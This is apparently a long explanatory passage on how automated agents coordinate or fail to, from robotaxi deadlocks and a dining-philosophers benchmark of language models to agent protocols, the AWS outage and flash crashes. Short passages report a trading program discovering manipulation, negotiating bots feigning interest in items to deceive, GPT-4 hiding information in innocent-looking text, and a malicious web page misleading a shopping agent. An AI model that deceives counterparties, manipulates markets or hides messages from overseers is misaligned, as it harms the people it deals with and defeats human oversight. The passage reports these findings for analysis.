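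When a program discovers the trick by itself, there is no such witness. Takanobu Mizuta showed in 2020 that a program learning to trade in a simulated market could find that manipulation was its best strategy, even though its builder had not intended this. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is better suited to these cases because it also lists effects, such as making it harder for others to identify genuine orders.

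In *quote stuffing*, a program submits and cancels orders so fast that competitors waste time processing them. The harm comes from the volume of messages rather than their content. Jared Egginton, Bonnie Van Ness and Robert Van Ness found bursts of quotes in over 74% of US-listed shares in 2010. Trading cost more during the bursts. A burst doesn't prove intent, since a faulty program can produce one by accident.

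Exchanges respond by limiting how many messages a firm may send per second and by charging firms that send too many orders for each trade. EU rules require exchanges to limit the ratio of orders to trades. A charge makes a nearly free signal costly, as with the restaurant booking. Exchanges could also make orders more binding by requiring each one to stand for a minimum time. But honest dealers would then be stuck with outdated prices whenever news broke, and would probably protect themselves by offering worse prices.

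### How software agents introduce themselves

Software assistants that shop or negotiate need to find each other before they can exchange offers. Computer scientists worked on this long before language models. In the Contract Net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, one program announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcing program awards the contract. In the late 1990s an industry group called FIPA defined a language with message types such as "inform" and "propose". A program was supposed to use "inform" only for what it believed. Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody outside a program can check what it believes, and proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create.

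The current protocols mostly do not address belief. In Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, an agent publishes a card with its name, web address, skills and accepted login methods. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and receives updates as the task moves through stages such as "working" and "completed". The content can be ordinary text, so two agents can negotiate a price, but A2A has no rules for bargaining. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data.

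Payment protocols come closer to Singh's proposal. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, a user can sign a *mandate* that lets an agent buy a certain item below a certain price. The shop signs the contents of the basket. If a dispute follows, both sides have a record of what the user authorised and what the shop offered.

By the start of 2026, these protocols were open standards with several competitors. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, took over A2A in June 2025, and a new foundation within it took over MCP that December. Google and Shopify introduced another shopping protocol in January 2026. The following month, NIST, the US standards agency, began an initiative on agent standards whose subjects include identity.

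A signature on an agent's card ties it to whoever holds the key, much as a car's signature ties a message to a certified device. It does not show whether the agent has the skills it advertises. A buyer also cannot tell whether two bids come from agents with the same principal, in which case they would not really be competing. A mandate proves that the user authorised a purchase up to £100, but not that the agent tried to pay less. The signatures will also all be valid if a malicious web page has misled an agent into buying the wrong item within its limit.

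### Whether people can still read the signals

When machines adjust their messages to suit each other, people may not be able to understand them. Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook saw this in 2017 with programs that bargained over hats, books and balls. When both programs learned at once, their messages drifted from human language, so the researchers let only one learn at a time. Even when the messages were readable, some programs used them to deceive, pretending to want a worthless item so that they could give it up later as a concession.

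The driving experiments give some reason for optimism. *LangCoop* (2025) argues that messages in ordinary language let human operators understand and verify what cars tell each other. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, agrees that language makes intentions easier to inspect, but says real use would still require precise timing and safety checks. In the experiment by Cui and colleagues, the cars developed a code because they handled elaborate English poorly, but it consisted of words like "hold" and "go", which a person can read faster than the sentences they replaced.

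But a person who understands a car's message may still misjudge what the car will do. In the same experiment, one group of cars learned by correcting past mistakes, and their messages did not always match their actions. Ordinary text can also conceal a second message. In 2024, Sumeet Motwani and colleagues found that GPT-4 had some ability to hide information in innocent-looking text, while weaker models had hardly any.

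A signal can be readable without being in English. The basic safety message is a string of binary code, but anyone with the published standard can decode it. By contrast, some cars in research projects share the internal numbers of a neural network, for which no dictionary exists. Requiring companies to publish what their messages mean would therefore help investigators more than requiring machines to write in sentences.

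Writing messages in English takes time. The small model used by Cui and colleagues took 0.14 seconds per message when messages averaged 28 bytes and 0.44 seconds when they averaged 298, or roughly a millisecond for each extra character. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 4 metres in the additional time. The messages needed little bandwidth, less than 0.01 megabits per second. Using English did not clearly reduce performance. In three tests where cars warned each other of hidden hazards, the debriefed cars succeeded in 92% to 94% of cases, compared with 81% to 91% for a system that shares neural-network data. However, that system had to interpret laser scans, while the cars using English received a ready-made description of the scene.

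Even readable messages would come too fast for anyone to follow live. Fifty cars near a busy junction, each broadcasting ten times a second, produce 500 messages a second. Readability mostly helps people who examine the records after something goes wrong.

Pedestrians need to know what a car will do before they step off the kerb, and they can't receive its radio messages. Axios' *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018) reported that there was no industry standard for how driverless cars should show their intentions. Ford was trying a blinking light bar above the windscreen, and Drive.ai used screens with English text. If two robotaxis agree by radio which of them will go first, a person waiting to cross sees two cars stop and one of them suddenly move. The cars could make the agreement visible if the one giving way stayed well back and the other pulled off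 slowly, which would take a second or two longer.

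## Deadlocks and how they are broken

Cars that have no way to settle who goes first may all end up waiting. This is a *deadlock*, a state in which each agent waits for another and none can proceed. A *tie-breaking rule* prevents it by deciding which of several equally placed agents goes first. Human drivers often manage without one because someone gets impatient and goes, or kindly lets another driver go.

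### The standoff in Austin

An October 2026 video from Austin appears to show a deadlock among a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab. Herger posted the clip without naming the city or a cause. 快科技 gives a fuller account. The video shows a white Waymo Jaguar and Zoox's box-shaped vehicle face to face, with the Cybercab caught in the jam. The person filming said that the Waymo edged forward and that the Cybercab backed up and returned several times. The explanation that the three companies' cars cannot negotiate with each other is commentary, and 快科技 cites no data from the cars. It also does not report how long they were stuck or which one moved first.

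The explanation is plausible, but cars from a single company get stuck too. IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street* describes a December 2025 clip of three Waymos on a dead-end street. Two were so close that their front wings seemed to touch, and the third had stopped facing them. Residents could not get out of their driveways.

Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, relays a Cybercab passenger's account of another Austin case, from early November 2026. A Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab. A second Waymo then pulled up behind, and the Cybercab could not move. It was fairly clear that the Waymo in the wrong lane ought to back up, but a rule about who goes first does not help much if that car does not detect that it is in the wrong lane.

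Some deadlocks end without help. Miami New Times describes a video from South Florida in which two driverless cars were stuck at a turn until one of them turned right seconds later.

These clips can't show how often robotaxis get stuck, because people rarely film them passing each other smoothly. Meetings between rival fleets are becoming more common, at least in Austin. 快科技 calls Austin the only city in the world where all three services operate, and puts Waymo's fleet there at about 250 cars. Tesla had registered more than 1,000 robotaxis in Texas by late October, according to Alvarez.

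### Why identical agents cannot break a tie

Two Waymos nose to nose resemble a problem that computer scientists analysed around 1980. Suppose two cars with the same program meet in the middle of a narrow street that looks the same from both ends. The program is *deterministic*, so the same memory and the same sensor readings always produce the same action. The cars then go through these steps:

1. Both start with the same memory.
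2. Both get the same readings, which show a narrow street and a car facing them.
3. Both therefore take the same action. They both creep forward, both wait or both reverse.
4. The street still looks the same from both ends, and the two memories still match, so the cars return to step 2.

For the cars to get past each other, one has to go while the other gives way, but these steps always have both cars do the same thing. More elaborate instructions don't help. If the cars are programmed to reverse after waiting ten seconds, both reverse, find the road clear and drive back in. Computer scientists call this a *livelock*, in which the agents keep moving but make no progress.

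Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical computers connected in a ring, with no names to tell them apart, cannot reliably choose a leader by any deterministic method. In the *dining philosophers*, a puzzle Edsger Dijkstra devised in the 1960s, five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the left fork first, no forks remain and everybody waits forever for the right one. Daniel Lehmann and Michael Rabin used an argument similar to Angluin's in 1981 to show that no deterministic rule can solve the puzzle if every philosopher follows the same rule and nobody coordinates them from outside.

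A similar deadlock can occur at an American four-way stop. Whoever arrives first goes first, and if two cars arrive together, the driver on the left gives way to the one on the right. When four cars arrive together, each has another on its right, so the rule requires all of them to wait, and in practice one driver breaks the deadlock by waving another through.

Real cars are never in identical positions. One stops ten centimetres further forward, or detects the other a few milliseconds sooner. Such a difference may have freed the cars in South Florida. But cautious software can ignore small differences. If a car goes first only when it arrived at least half a second earlier, both cars will treat any smaller gap as a tie.

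The proof does not cover the October standoff in Austin, because the three cars ran different programs. They could still have got stuck if, for example, each program made another car responsible for reversing. A rule shared by all three companies might have helped. Two Waymos already share their rules, but they need some difference between them that the rules can be based on.

### Language models at the philosophers' table

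*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) had language models play the dining philosophers. It used five copies of one model, each of which saw only its own two forks. At every step, all five simultaneously chose to take a fork, put forks down or wait. An agent that held both forks ate a meal and released them. A run counted as a deadlock if every fork was taken and no agent held two, or if the agents had not eaten enough meals after 30 steps.

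| Agents | Runs ending in deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.15 |

A program that picked its moves at random got stuck less often than any of the language models, although its lead over GPT-5.2 could be chance with only 20 or 30 runs each. It ate less than the three best models because it wasted many moves. Copies of a language model share its habits, so if all five tend to reach for the same side, the result is nearly the same as if they were deterministic, even though their output has some randomness.

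When the agents acted one at a time, three of the five models never deadlocked. If each agent reaches left in turn, only the last one finds its right-hand fork already gone, which gives it a reason to act differently. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of these runs, mostly because its agents waited until time ran out.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to help Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had failed most often when the agents acted at the same time.

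| Change | Runs ending in deadlock |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Instruction to sometimes wait a turn or two | 0% |
| Even-numbered agents reach right first, odd-numbered left | 0% |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

With one round of messages, all the agents announce their plans at the same time and cannot discuss a clash. With three rounds, they can divide the forks between them, and about three quarters of the time they took the action they had announced. The larger table probably helped because a deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one fork, which is less likely with ten agents than with five.

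The paper concludes that the protocol determines the outcome, not the model's capability. That is too strong, because failure rates under the same protocol ranged from 25% to 90% across models. The experiment also tested the remedies on only one model, with 20 runs for most of them, and no deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true deadlock rate as high as 16%. But there are good theoretical reasons to expect numbering and random waits to work. Beyond the theory, the experiment mainly shows that a language model will follow such a rule if the prompt includes it.

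Newer models still deadlock. In a follow-up, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had the agents act in a shuffled order for five rounds. With five philosophers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. Mistral-Small, a smaller model, deadlocked in 17% and never ate a meal, while the Claude agents ate about 2.6 meals per run. Mistral-Small still scored 0.83 overall, close to the 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7, because avoiding deadlock earned a whole point. A robotaxi company that counted only standoffs would make the same mistake, since a car that never entered narrow streets would get a perfect score.

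### Random waiting

Early computer networks relied on random waiting to break ties. Robert Metcalfe and David Boggs described Ethernet in 1976 as a single cable that many computers shared. If two computers transmitted at once, they garbled each other's data. In the version that became standard, each computer then waits for a random number of short time slots before it tries again. It picks from 2 slots after the first clash, 4 after the second and 8 after the third. Two computers pick the same slot with a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, so the chance that they still clash after three tries is

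1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64.

The doubling also works without anyone knowing how many computers are competing. When there are many, they keep clashing, and the range grows until it is wide enough for all of them.

Waiting for a randomly drawn slot causes a delay that depends on the length of a slot. On the original Ethernet, a slot lasted about 51 millionths of a second, so eight of them took less than half a millisecond. For two cars, a slot must be long enough for one to notice the other moving. If that takes two seconds, a car that draws the last of eight slots waits 14 seconds.

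Random waiting can also be unfair, because a computer that has just won is likely to win again. Suppose computers A and B clash and A wins. A has more data to send and clashes with B again. A picks from 2 slots because this is the first clash for its new data, while B picks from 4 because this is its second clash. Of the eight equally likely combinations, A goes first in five, B goes first in one and they clash again in two.

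Lehmann and Rabin also used randomness to solve the philosophers' problem. Each philosopher flips a coin to decide which fork to pick up first. If the other fork is taken, the philosopher puts the first one back and flips again. With probability 1, somebody will eventually eat, but an unlucky philosopher may starve while the neighbours eat. Lehmann and Rabin therefore added a second version in which philosophers who have just eaten defer to hungry neighbours.

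### Labels and the rule in the cockpit

Two aircraft on a collision course may not have time for several tries. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders and tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. If both aircraft have TCAS, the first unit to choose a direction sends the other a message that rules out the same direction. Each transponder has a unique 24-bit address, and if both units choose "climb" at the same moment, the one with the higher address reverses its choice.

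The numbers work as long as they are different and both units apply the same rule, even though they have nothing to do with which aircraft ought to climb. The arrangement meets little resistance because the two crews have almost the same interest. Neither much minds whether it climbs or descends, as long as the other does the opposite.

When two self-driving cars meet head-on in a narrow street, the one that gives way loses time. If the car with the lower registration number always went first, a company whose cars had high numbers would always have to give way to its competitors. Software could combine the numbers with the date so that the order changed every day. Cameras could read the numbers from the plates, so the cars wouldn't need a radio link. The companies would still have to agree on the formula, and on what to do when the car that should reverse has another car behind it.

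A label also only works if everybody obeys the outcome. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, the DHL crew followed TCAS, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people on board. The two TCAS units had given compatible instructions, but the controller did not know what those instructions were when he gave the Russian crew his own. International rules now make clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it.

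### Auctions at junctions

An auction takes urgency into account, whereas a random draw or a label can send an empty taxi ahead of a passenger who is about to miss a train. *Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies* (Santos, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) examines an auction scheme that Matteo Vasirani and Sascha Ossowski published in 2012. The scheme adds a bid to each request a car makes to reserve its path through a junction. The junction's computer collects sealed bids for a short time and picks a set of winners whose paths don't conflict. The winners pay what they bid, and the others can bid again in the next round.

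In simulation, drivers who spent more got through faster. No bid could eliminate the delay, because a rich driver may be behind a poor one. The average delay was longer than under first come, first served, and the difference grew with traffic, because the computer picks the highest bidders even when another set of cars would clear the junction sooner.

Vasirani and Ossowski tried to recover the lost time by having each junction set a minimum price that follows demand:

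new price = old price × (1 + z/s)

Here s is the number of cars that the junction can best handle from one approach, and z is how many more than that want to cross. If s is 20, a price of 10 cents rises to 15 cents when 30 cars want to cross and falls to 5 when only 10 do. In a simulation based on Madrid's main roads, this pricing spread traffic across more junctions and beat first come, first served. But the comparison favoured the auction, because under first come, first served the simulated drivers took the route that would be fastest on empty roads. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better information about busy junctions, which a city could provide without charging anyone.

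The scheme also has legal problems. Spanish law treats roads as public property that everyone may use, and Santos and colleagues argue that a junction nobody can cross for free would violate freedom of movement. The minimum price has no upper limit, and because each junction sets its own, prices can rise at every junction at once when a whole district is busy. Santos and colleagues propose a maximum price, along with either free passage for cars willing to wait or a free alternative route.

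When two robotaxis block each other on a narrow side street, there is no auctioneer, but one could pay the other to reverse. If going first is worth 40 cents to robotaxi A and reversing costs robotaxi B 25 cents, a payment of 30 cents leaves both better off. However, such payments would also give companies a reason to park cars in narrow streets and wait to be paid to move.

### Bidding wars on a blockchain

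Open auctions among trading programs have already gone badly. Ethereum, a public blockchain, records transactions in batches called blocks. Until 2022, computers called miners assembled the blocks and usually put the transactions with the highest fees first. Suppose a token costs $100 on one Ethereum exchange and $101 on another. Anyone can profit by buying at $100 and selling at $101, but the first trade to go through closes the gap.

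Philip Daian and colleagues described the resulting contests in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019). Pending transactions were public, so a trading bot could see a rival's fee and offer more, and the rival could respond within a fraction of a second. The usual software accepted a replacement only if its fee was at least about 10% higher. A $1 fee passes $100 after 49 raises of 10%, which programs can make in seconds. The losers' transactions usually went into the block behind the winner's and failed because the profit was gone, but the losers still paid a fee.

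Other users suffered too, because the failed transactions took up block space and the bids drove up fees. Daian and colleagues also warned that the money at stake could tempt miners to rewrite recent blocks and take the profits themselves, which would undermine the record everyone relied on.

In 2021 Flashbots, an organisation Daian co-founded, opened a private channel where bots could send sealed bids directly to miners. A losing bid never reached the blockchain and cost its sender nothing, which removed most of the reason for open bidding wars. After Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, specialised firms called builders took over most block assembly and bid against each other to have their blocks chosen. This is less wasteful, but by late 2024 two builders produced most of Ethereum's blocks, which gave them considerable influence over whose transactions went first.

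Processing transactions in order of arrival would not have ended the contest, because traders then compete on speed. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, used this rule until 2025, and traders spent money on faster connections to it. Arbitrum now auctions a head start of 200 milliseconds.

### What an arbiter costs

An *arbiter* is a party that decides for the others, such as an auctioneer or the computer that grants reservations at a junction. It can settle a tie at once and can weigh urgency or fairness, and the agents only have to obey. But they all have to be able to reach it, so when it fails, everyone may have to stop. They also have to trust it. Rival robotaxi companies would probably need a public arbiter, and a city or state would have to build it and accept liability for its decisions.

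Even an arbiter can get stuck on a tie. In a computer, for example, a small circuit decides which of two electrical signals arrived first. If they arrive almost together, the circuit can stay undecided, and no fixed time limit guarantees that it will settle. Engineers give it a little more time, because the chance that it is still undecided shrinks exponentially with time.

### Bots that undo each other's edits

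Wikipedia has relied on people to settle disputes between its bots, the programs that volunteers run to repair links, correct formatting and remove vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) reported that bots had been undoing each other's edits, in some cases for years. On the English Wikipedia, a bot reverted other bots 105 times on average between 2001 and 2010, while a person reverted other people about three times.

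Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker reanalysed the bots' edits later that year and found that most of the reverts were routine upkeep. The original study had counted an edit as a revert if it restored an earlier version of a page, which can happen without any disagreement. Suppose the page "NYC" sends readers to "New York City", and an editor renames that article "City of New York". A bot updates "NYC" to match. If the editor changes the name back a year later, another bot restores the old link. The original study would count this as one bot reverting the other, though both did what their operators wanted.

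A change of policy caused another large batch of reverts. Bots had spent years adding links between the language editions of each article. In 2013 Wikipedia moved these links to a central database, and bots deleted the old ones from the articles.

Geiger and Halfaker found some real conflicts between bots, but they were rare. The count of reverts could not distinguish conflict from maintenance because it left out what happened between the edits. If an article was renamed in that time, the second bot has a good reason to undo the first one's work. The bots are in a livelock if they keep reversing each other's edits when nothing else has changed. Anyone who wants to run a bot on the English Wikipedia needs approval from other volunteers, and administrators can block a bot that misbehaves.

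### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Programs can also do serious damage by overwriting each other's work just once. On the night of 19 October 2025, one such overwrite in Northern Virginia disabled DynamoDB, a cloud database service from Amazon Web Services. Amazon describes the failure in detail in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*.

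Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. Amazon updates these addresses automatically as it adds or removes machines. A program called the Planner writes plans listing the addresses to use, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply them. The copies work independently in separate locations so that updates can continue if one fails. When two plans conflict, the newer one should take effect.

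That night, the programs went through the following steps. The plan numbers are made up for illustration.

1. Enactor A checked that plan 100 was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner kept producing plans. Enactor B picked up plan 120 and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. Enactor A finally reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced plan 120 with plan 100. Its check from step 1 was out of date by then.
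4. Enactor B had finished and was deleting plans much older than 120. It deleted plan 100, which was now in use, and this removed every address from the entry.

Programs that looked up DynamoDB now got no address. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Customers had trouble connecting to DynamoDB for almost three hours.

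This was a *race condition*, in which the result depends on the order in which programs happen to finish. It was not a deadlock, because none of the programs was waiting for another. Each plan was already labeled with its age, and the Enactors had a sensible tie-breaking rule, but Enactor A applied the rule when it started the job instead of when it changed the entry. Many databases prevent this by making the check and the change a single step, and reject any update with a lower number than the last one. A car has the same problem if it sees that a narrow street is clear and enters two seconds later without looking again.

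Amazon could also have used a lock, which lets only one Enactor work at a time. But if an Enactor crashed while it held the lock, the other two could not work, which defeats the purpose of having three. Engineers usually make locks expire for this reason, but a slow Enactor might then resume after its lock had expired and overwrite newer work. The database would therefore still have to check the plan's number when writing. Amazon switched off both the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add safeguards against applying a wrong plan.

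## Speed and feedback in automated markets

The Amazon outage began when one program acted on an out-of-date check. Trading programs can crash a market without a fault like this, because every sale changes the price that the other programs respond to.

A market is *liquid* when people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much, which requires plenty of orders in the order book near the current price. *Market makers* supply many of those orders. They offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference. Because the price of what they hold could fall, they limit how much they own, and stop buying or start selling when they reach that limit. *High-frequency traders*, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, now do much of the market making, often with no duty to continue when prices fall.

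### How selling leads to more selling

Many investors use programs that sell when the price drops, which is a sensible way to limit a loss. Suppose selling 1,000 shares lowers the price by $1, and every $1 fall leads these programs to sell another 800 shares. If somebody sells 1,000 shares, the price falls by $1, the programs sell 800 shares, the price falls another 80 cents, and so on. The table compares this with a market in which half the buyers have left, so that selling 1,000 shares lowers the price by $2.

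| Price fall | Usual number of buyers | Half as many buyers |
|---|---|---|
| After the first sale | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| After the programs respond | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| After they respond again | $0.64 | $5.12 |
| Total if this continues | $5.00 | No limit until buyers return or the programs run out of shares |

The programs follow the same rule in both columns. The outcome depends on whether each response is smaller or larger than the one before, as with the line of cars on cruise control. A market can also move from the left column to the right by itself, because market makers buy as prices fall until their holdings are full, and then stop.

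A person who sees that nothing has happened to the company can stop a fall in its share price by buying shares. But if each round of trading takes a few milliseconds, the fall may be over before anyone notices it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. The main official account is a joint report by two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). It was published that September and is available from the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, later analysed the trades in the E-mini, the contract in which the fall began. The E-mini's price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and one contract was then worth about $50,000.

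The two accounts give the following sequence, in New York time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | With the market already nervous, an investment firm starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:32–2:41 | Fast traders and others buy the contracts. Some buyers sell shares at the same time, which spreads the pressure to the stock market. |
| 2:41–2:45 | The price falls about 3% in four minutes. Fast traders sell some 2,000 contracts that they bought earlier. |
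| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but add only about 200 to their combined holdings. |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software pauses trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then climbs. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to where it was before the fall. |

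The firm's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. In the firm's earlier sale of this size, people entered some of the orders by hand, and its programs took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours, according to the joint report, while the whole of this sale took about 20 minutes.

Trading volume is a poor guide to how many buyers there are. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 9% of that, or 900. If fast traders then resell each contract ten times, those 900 sales become 9,900. The next minute, the program sells 9% of 19,900, or 1,791, and the minute after that 2,673, although no new investor has arrived. The real numbers were different, but fast traders did pass the same contracts back and forth, which the joint report compares to a game of hot potato.

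Kirilenko and colleagues classified 16 of more than 15,000 trading accounts as high-frequency traders. In the three days before the crash, these accounts made about a third of all trades by volume, but their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. Slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Together, the two groups could not have absorbed 75,000 contracts, or even the roughly 30,000 more that long-term investors sold than bought in the minutes before the crash.

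The fast traders' buying and selling also followed price changes in the same way during the crash as on the previous three days, so it is hard to blame a malfunction. The market needed somebody to hold the contracts for longer than a few seconds, which the programs did not normally do.

The exchange pauses trading for five seconds when a chain of automatic sales would move the E-mini by more than six index points, roughly half a percent. Traders can still place and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price. Five seconds is too short for anyone to investigate why prices have dropped, so the pause seems to have helped mainly by keeping falling prices from setting off more sales and by giving buy orders time to accumulate.

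No pause applied to an individual share on all exchanges at once. CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, reported that the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble and the consulting firm Accenture at about 2:46, but orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, when the E-mini was already recovering. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

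### What caused it

The joint report identifies the large sale as the trigger but does not name the seller. CNNMoney (2010) reported that it was widely thought to be Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas, which said that perhaps 250 other investors had traded the contract that day. The data company Nanex instead blamed floods of quotes and delays in price data. It argued that the seller's program had only waited for buyers to accept its price and had done most of its selling after the market hit bottom. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the program's sell orders took whatever price was available.

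The joint report's figures partly support Nanex. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts when the pause began, so it sold the other 40,000 afterwards, while prices were steady or rising. It was selling during both the crash and the recovery, and the main difference was whether buyers were there. A large sale may still have started the fall by using up the available buyers. Prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing in the same market that day, which may have made buyers scarcer. Both explanations could be true, and how much each contributed can't be determined from one event.

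### Crashes that last less than a second

Smaller crashes are much more common. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, in which the price changed at least ten times in a row in the same direction. They found 18,520 such moves, about a dozen per trading day. Moves lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000.

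The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, a common pattern in markets in which the number of events drops by the same factor each time the size doubles. The pattern broke down when Johnson and colleagues included crashes shorter than about 0.65 seconds and upward spikes shorter than about 0.95 seconds. They note that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to notice a checkmate. They argue that at shorter timescales the market abruptly changes from a mixture of people and machines to an "all-machine phase".

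One model suggests why machines might behave differently when trading without humans. Each trader follows a strategy based on the last m price movements, and there are 2^(m+1) different strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so their m is small. If m is 3, there are only 16 strategies, so 160 traders would average ten per strategy. Traders who share a strategy buy or sell at the same moment. If m is 9, there are 1,024 strategies, and traders seldom share one. Doubling the number of traders roughly doubles the price swings when m is 3, but raises them by only about 41% when m is 9, because many trades cancel out.

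The inference from the price data to this model is weak because the data do not show who was trading. Johnson and colleagues invited other explanations, and two groups soon proposed them.

#### Order-routing rules

*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) blames these crashes on the rules for sending orders between exchanges. US exchanges generally may not trade at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. A trader who wants to trade quickly can use an *intermarket sweep order*, which an exchange can fill immediately because the trader has sent separate orders to match the best prices at the other exchanges. But the rule protects only the best price on each exchange, not the next-best.

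Suppose exchange A has buyers for 100 shares at each of $10.00, $9.96, $9.93 and $9.90. Exchange B has buyers for 100 shares at $10.00 and 1,000 at $9.99. If a trader sells 500 shares immediately by sending 400 to A and 100 to B, the last shares at A sell for $9.90, 1% below the first, even though B still has buyers at $9.99.

Golub and colleagues studied 5,140 ultrafast events from four volatile months in 2008 and 2010 and traced 68% to sweep orders. In one, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and then returned to their previous price. The event involved 58 trades, and the last 57 were marked as sweep orders.

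Johnson and colleagues had doubted that a rule was responsible because upward and downward events were about equally common. That counts against a rule that applies only to falling prices, but the order-routing rule applies to both buying and selling. The 68% suggests that many events came from one trader's burst of orders and needed no loop between programs. Machines may still have been involved, since a fast program can send a sweep order. An SEC committee discussed the rule in 2015, and the rule was still in force and still controversial ten years later, according to the SEC's *Trade Through Prohibitions Roundtable Transcript*.

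#### Large orders and thin markets

A single order can also produce an ultrafast event if few buyers are waiting. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2017) examined 5,529 events among S&P 500 companies in 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60% of them, one order moved the best available price by at least 0.5%. In 40% to 45%, one order moved it enough to meet the 0.8% threshold on its own. A person could have placed any of these orders. Goldman Sachs shares, whose order book had gaps between prices, had 124 events in 2008, while Apple's heavily traded shares had nine.

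Braun and colleagues had times only to the nearest second, a serious limitation because most events are shorter than that. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the work with much more precise data. They found 526 events among 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines accounted for 444 of the 2021 events on a single day, when investors who had bet against certain shares rushed to buy them back. Even without these, the number almost doubled, though the two lists of companies differed slightly.

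Before an event, the gap between the best buying and selling prices usually widened, a sign that liquidity was falling. The largest price jumps also tended to follow periods of little trading. An order that moved the price a lot may therefore have been ordinary in size but arrived when few other orders were waiting. Most events occurred shortly after regular trading opened or closed, when traders cancel many orders.

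Henrichs and colleagues' evidence makes gaps in the order book a better general explanation than a new phase of machine behaviour. They also conclude that it does not matter whether people or machines trade, since both can cancel orders and leave a gap. But they could not see who cancelled the orders either, and programs can cancel far faster than people. Computers already handled most US trading in 2014, so comparing that year with 2021 cannot show what the market would be like without them.

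### Who buys when prices plunge

Some data sets identify fast traders. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found that fast traders on average bought when others were selling heavily and sold when others were buying. They found little evidence that fast traders caused the extreme moves. Fast traders traded against others in this way only when a single share was moving. When several shares moved at once, they took more liquidity than they supplied.

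Fast traders can soften small disturbances but still be absent from a general crash, when their buying would help most. A likely reason is that firms limit their holdings. A firm willing to hold $10 million of shares can spend it all on one falling company, but only $1 million each on ten. Losses on the first few may also force it to sell the rest. An average over many ordinary days would mostly reflect the traders' effect on small disturbances.

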